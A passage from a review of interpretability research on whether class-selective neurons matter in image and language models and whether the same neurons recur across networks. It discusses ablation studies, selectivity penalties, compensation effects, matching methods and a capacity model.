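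However, Bau and colleagues chose neurons by how much damage removing them does, and then looked at what they respond to. Their experiment shows that the network relies on a few neurons for each class and that some of these detect relevant concepts, but not that a typical concept detector matters. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical about such ablation results. It puts the average loss for a class at about 8% and argues that removing all 37 aeroplane detectors from a ResNet would probably do little to its recognition of aeroplanes. The loss from removing 20 well-chosen neurons suggests that groups can matter far more than that, but a group chosen by concept could matter less than one chosen for its effect.

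### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned its task with that neuron in place. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what training rewards. They minimised

classification loss − α × average class selectivity,

where the average is over all convolutional layers. A negative α pushes selectivity down during training and a positive α pushes it up. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. They trained 20 copies of each network for every value of α, using Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and CIFAR-10.

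| Network | Images | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | About −2 points |
| Similar to VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| Similar to VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

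Raising selectivity reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy significantly, and a large increase reduced it from 52% to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so those layers could still separate classes along combinations of neurons.

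Trained networks can therefore have many class-selective neurons without needing them to perform well, so finding many in a survey doesn't show that the task requires them. This result may not hold for every kind of concept, because the index compares averages for whole classes. If every class had the same share of sunset pictures, the index would miss a neuron that responds only to sunsets, and the penalty would not affect it.

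Networks may develop class-selective neurons because they help early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but it did almost as well as normal when the same penalty began in the second pass or later.

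Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are leftovers from a brief period when they helped the network learn. The evidence is only suggestive, because the strong penalty they used might disrupt the start of training in other ways. In the last group of layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and ablating the most selective neurons did more damage than ablating random ones.

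### Compensation by other neurons

A neuron may contribute to a network's output even if ablating it has little effect, because the rest of the network may make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model that was recalling facts, another attention layer had a larger effect than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads (the parts of an attention layer) in several models, though it was only partial and varied a great deal.

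Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain compensation without assuming any part of the network reacts to damage. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that respond very differently to true and false statements. Giving these neurons the activations they would have on the opposite kind of statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53–57%.

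A reduction of 53–57% means that the neurons carry a little over a quarter of the signal, which is still a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands. If they carried the whole signal, the swap would reverse the model's preference, which is a reduction of 200%. Ahmad and colleagues describe the reduction as more than half of the total effect, which overstates the neurons' share.

Other neurons work against these main ones even when the model is intact. Their contribution to the right answer is approximately

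*E* = *a* + *γλ*,

where *λ* is 1 when the main neurons are intact, 0 when their signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Take a neuron with *a* = 1 and *γ* = −3. It normally contributes −2, so it opposes the right answer, but it contributes +1 once the main signal is gone. An experimenter who only compared the model before and after ablation would think that this neuron had stepped in to help. Of 81 neurons and other directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 had a reliably negative *γ*. They had picked these 81 because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so such opposition may be much rarer elsewhere.

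Different sets of neurons can also produce the same change. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step gives Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model is asked only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, the intermediate answer then became more likely than the right one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that were each enough to change the answer.

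### Selective neurons in current language models

Recent ablation studies have produced conflicting evidence about whether selective neurons matter in language models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which also process images. They looked for neurons that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and for neurons that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. Ablating the top 1% of neurons on either contrast did no more damage to the corresponding ability than ablating random neurons. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least responsive neurons did the most damage. But the researchers used only ten stories of each kind to rank tens of thousands of neurons, so many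 of the top 1% may have been there by chance.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used much more data in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they used 500 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences to find the 1% of neurons that best separated the two. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy on 500 new pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points for DeepSeek's model to 20.9 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, so even this result doesn't hold for every model.

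The clearest evidence of specialisation comes from neurons chosen for their effect on the model's answers. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks across four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much every neuron affected the answer, then disrupted the 0.1% with the largest effect. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The models therefore depend on different neurons for different kinds of task. As with the ski resort neurons, the result doesn't show that neurons chosen for their selectivity would matter as much.

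The choice of replacement value can also create a misleading effect. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting neurons to zero can harm a model just by giving later layers values they never normally receive. Yavuz found an example in a model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 neurons their activations from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations barely varied between questions, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city, which the comparison with random neurons alone would not have revealed.

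Averages can hide specific damage in language models too. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons selective for expressions of time, such as "yesterday", made larger models worse at identifying those expressions but slightly better overall. Ablating neurons selective for the person performing an action made medium-sized models better at identifying that person. But the researchers retrained the models after each ablation, so other neurons could have taken over the role of the ablated ones.

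Learned features can also be selective without being necessary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 that each respond to one name. Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for the name it responds to, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly after fifteen of these features were removed together.

Measurements of a single neuron's importance may be too noisy to show whether networks depend on their selective neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored each neuron's importance to reasoning twice, once on each half of a dataset. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.06 for single neurons, but 0.78 for groups of 100. Even a perfect predictor of a neuron's true importance would correlate with such unreliable single-neuron scores at only about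 0.3. A weak correlation between selectivity and importance could therefore be due to noise in the scores rather than a weak relationship in the network.

Single neurons can still have a clear effect when the task is narrow enough. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills digits into a puzzle grid, on boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Fixing the neuron or neurons for one cell at their average value lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59, and the model switched to filling in the other cell.

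## Do the same selective neurons appear in other networks?

A neuron that reappears when researchers retrain a network from different random weights is probably selective because of something the networks share, such as their task, data or architecture, rather than an accident in one training run. The Trump neuron, for example, appeared in every version of CLIP that OpenAI's team examined. Testing for recurrence also doesn't require a list of concepts, which would be limited, because researchers can match neurons between networks without first deciding what the neurons respond to.

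### How researchers match neurons

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one network to resemble neuron 12 in another. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both networks, record every neuron's activation at every position, and correlate each neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. Two networks with 100,000 neurons each require ten billion correlations.

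Sampling error is a minor problem here, because over 10 million tokens the correlation between two unrelated neurons would typically be about 0.0003. The larger problem is that neurons can correlate without corresponding to each other. Suppose one network has a dog neuron and a snow neuron, while a second network has one neuron for the sum of the dog and snow signals and one for their difference. If the two signals are independent and equally strong, every neuron in the first network has a correlation of 0.71 (ignoring the sign) with every neuron in the second, even though the second network has no separate dog or snow neuron.

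One solution is to subtract the correlation that a neuron would have with random directions in the other network. Another is to keep only mutual nearest neighbours, which are pairs in which each neuron correlates more with its partner than with any other neuron in its partner's network. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so a count of matches means little without a control. If the correlations between two sets of *N* neurons were independent random numbers, each pair would have a 1 in 2*N* − 1 chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, and the rule would still match about half of the neurons.

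### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five medium-sized GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models. For each of the 98,304 MLP neurons in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layers, and averaged the four differences. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no particular threshold is principled.

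Only 1,253 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Those two models have the same number of neurons, so size alone can't explain the difference. A neuron's best correlation varied little from one copy to the next, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all four.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families by inspecting many of them and running several hundred automated tests:

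- Unigram neurons, the most common kind, respond to one particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it. There were universal neurons of this type for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, such as a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text the model has read.
- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
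- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada.

Almost all the universal neurons in later layers also raised or lowered the probability of a recognisable group of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050.

The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active. The activations of other neurons mostly followed a rough bell curve, as expected if each neuron mixes many signals. This is consistent with the universal neurons being more selective, but, as in image models, a rarely active neuron doesn't necessarily respond to anything people recognise. The families include only universal neurons, so they don't show how many of the other 97,000 neurons would have fitted one.

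A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% were still universal at later stages, so most are not temporary coincidences.

### Alignment across networks and brains

Even if few neurons are universal, neurons may still recur across networks more than other directions do. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) contrasts the hypothesis that networks converge on the same neurons with the hypothesis that they converge only on the same overall geometry, with arbitrary axes. Rotating one network's axes should make them match another network's neurons less well under the first hypothesis, but make no difference under the second. In image networks, the axes matched better than chance across different random seeds, architectures and training data, which supports the first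 hypothesis.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the question to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of vision networks, hearing networks and the brain's sensory areas align across systems better than random rotations do. These axes also come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

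*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that image networks have class-selective neurons even though they are not trained on how much faces, places and food matter to people. The brain's selective responses to these categories could reflect that importance, but biology alone can't explain why selective neurons also appear in the networks. The paper proposes that selective axes help a network perform its task when its nonlinear functions treat some directions differently from others.

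De Varda and colleagues applied the same test to 12 language models. They gave the models 627 sentences and matched each unit in one model with its most correlated unit in another. They then measured how strongly the two units in each pair correlated on sentences they had not used for matching.

| What they matched the models' units with | Original axes | Randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units in another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
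| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better for every model in all three comparisons, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. But it is small, and in every case the best rotation the researchers found did better still. Random directions in one language model match the units of another almost as well as the first model's own units do, so a high raw correlation is weak evidence that the same neuron appears in both.

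The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it. But De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect privileged axes than in an MLP. The brain data came from fMRI, which measures small volumes of tissue that each contain many cells, so those two rows are not evidence about single brain cells.

### Recurring neurons in larger models

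Dravid and colleagues examined how the recurrence of neurons across models changes with model size, in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They matched MLP neurons between models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and Meta's OPT, and called the mutual nearest neighbours Rosetta Neurons. For language models, they used about 10 million tokens. Different models split text into different tokens, so they averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. For image models, they used 50,000 generated images to match a network that generates images with one that analyses them.

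In both kinds of model, the number of recurring neurons grew roughly as *N*^α, where *N* is the number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. At α = 0.6, this fiftyfold increase would raise the number of recurring neurons about tenfold, so their share of all neurons would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

The fits have R² around 0.99, but each curve is based on only three to six model sizes. That is enough to show that the number grows more slowly than the network, but not that it follows an exact power law.

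Larger models often differ in other ways too, such as how much text they were trained on. Dravid and colleagues therefore compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

| Model | Neurons | Recurring before training | Recurring after 1,000 steps | Recurring at the end | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 17% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 13% |
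| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 9% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5% |

The exponent at the end of training was 0.68. The 9% share for Pythia-160M is about seven times what Gurnee and colleagues found, probably because mutual nearest neighbours can have any correlation. The share of neurons that recur therefore depends on the matching rule.

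Dravid and colleagues used two controls. The first was untrained networks, which had few matches and no consistent trend with size. In the second, they shuffled the positions in one trained model's data, so that each activation was compared with the other model's response to a different piece of text. Only 20 to 100 matches remained. This is far fewer than the half of neurons that would match if the correlations were independent, presumably because many neurons in a network behave alike and so share the same nearest neighbour.

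The controls show that the matches depend on training and on giving both models the same text. Neither control tests whether neurons recur more than random directions do, because each also removes the learned information that the two networks share. A random rotation would keep that information, as it did in the GPT-2 study.

If a larger network has more near-duplicate neurons, fewer of them can be mutual nearest neighbours. This could also lower the share of recurring neurons, even if every neuron had a counterpart. Dravid and colleagues partly addressed this by allowing each neuron several nearest neighbours. They found more matches, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range well below 1.

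One family of image models, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. Its developers added constraints on its intermediate layers during training, so the pattern may depend on how a model is trained.

### Are recurring neurons more selective?

Dravid and colleagues tested whether neurons in image models are selective by showing GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, they tested five sets of 100 recurring neurons and five sets of 100 others. As the models got larger, the share of recurring neurons that passed rose, while the share of other neurons that passed fell.

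They tested the judge by having it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test was easy, because five of the images were the neuron's next most activating ones and the other five came from the bottom half of its activation range. The judge also saw only the top 0.04% of the images, where neurons tend to look most selective.

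For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the direction that represents each possible next token. They calculated the kurtosis of these similarities, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The average rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed near zero for others. This measures a neuron's effect on the output rather than what it responds to, and a few extreme neurons can dominate the average. However, the kurtosis of the neurons' inputs differed in a similar way between recurring and other neurons, in both language and image models.

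Of the two neurons in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript, only the highly selective one was a recurring neuron. Dravid and colleagues chose both before running the test, using different text, so they did not select the pair for its result, but this is evidence from only one pair.

These trends may explain why earlier surveys did not find larger models easier to interpret. If the recurring neurons become more selective as models grow but make up a smaller share of the total, a typical neuron can become less selective even as the best examples improve. Someone who looks only at striking neurons would then be more misled about the rest in larger models.

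Recurring neurons also matter for a model's predictions. Zeroing the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that recur in GPT-2 made its predictions sharply worse, and did more damage than zeroing as many other neurons in the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so part of the damage may come from their larger effect whenever they are active.

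### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by combining superposition with the assumption that some features matter more than others. They assume that the *r*th most important feature has importance proportional to *r*^(−β), with β above 1. A feature's isolation score *s* is the variance it causes in its best neuron divided by the variance that everything else causes there. A feature with *s* = 4 accounts for 80% of that neuron's variance.

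The network then chooses the scores that maximise

Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*,

where *w*ᵣ is the importance of feature *r* and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than further purifying one that is already clean. The limit means that a network with twice as many neurons has twice as much isolation to distribute.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any. That value is *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), so 1 + *s*ᵣ must be proportional to importance:

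1 + *s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β for features up to rank *r*₀, and *s*ᵣ = 0 for the rest.

Adding up the scores shows that *r*₀^β grows roughly in proportion to *N*, so *r*₀ grows roughly as *N*^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to recur grows at the same rate. If the exponent 1/β is 0.6, β is about 1.7.

The formula also predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as networks grow. With ten times as many neurons, 1 + *s* rises about tenfold for a feature that already has its own neuron. A feature that accounted for 80% of its neuron's variance (1 + *s* = 5) would then account for 98% (1 + *s* = 50). In this model, the expected correlation between the matching neurons in two equally large networks also rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The less important features remain mixed together, and each network can mix them differently.

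The measured exponents are weak evidence for this explanation, because every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β, and Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately. Their simulations recover the predicted exponents but assume the predicted isolation scores, so they mainly check the mathematics and the matching method. The growing gap in selectivity is better evidence, because the model would have been wrong if recurring neurons had become less selective. The model also assumes, rather than shows, that training leads networks to allocate their capacity optimally.

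### Other reasons for a match

Similar neurons can appear in different networks because of simple properties of the text. Every language model has to process common words, and unigram neurons were the most common type of universal neuron in GPT-2. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't rule out this explanation, because a network may need training before it has a neuron for a common word. Shuffling the positions doesn't rule it out either, because that also pairs activations on different words.

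In the two largest Pythia models in the table, 1.6 and 1.9 times as many neurons recurred after 1,000 training steps as at the end of training. At step 1,000, the models had processed about 2 billion of their eventual 300 billion tokens and had probably learned little beyond which words are common and which tend to appear together, so many of the early matches may reflect these token statistics. A neuron that responds only to the word "on" is selective, but not for the kind of concept that made the famous neurons interesting.

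Recurring neurons in larger models seem to respond to more specialised text. In the Pythia models, the share of these neurons' top examples that came from code and mathematics rose with model size, but it did not rise for random non-recurring neurons. Code and mathematics also contain distinctive tokens, though, so the neurons may be responding to those tokens rather than to context. Subtracting each neuron's average activation for the current token before matching would test this more directly, because only responses to context could then produce a match.

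Some neurons recur across networks without being selective for a concept. Position neurons are one example, and Gurnee and colleagues also found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. A recurring neuron can also be polysemantic, because two neurons that both respond strongly to "on" can be highly correlated even if their weaker responses have nothing in common. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate neurons within one network may similarly respond alike to common features but differ on rarer ones.

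Shared training data is less likely to explain all the matches in image models. Dravid and colleagues found neurons that recur across networks trained to generate images, to match images with text and to fill in missing parts of images. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, which covers 162 models, found dimensions that recur across architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the macaque visual system. However, these dimensions are not individual neurons, so they show that the networks learn similar things but don't show that they store them in the same way.

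A neuron that doesn't recur may still be selective, because one network might have a single neuron for a concept that another splits between two. Networks can also have much more in common than the small share of neurons that match. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that very different image networks share a set of underlying dimensions, and that fewer than ten of these preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain. Some transcoder features that don't copy any neuron also recur between training runs.
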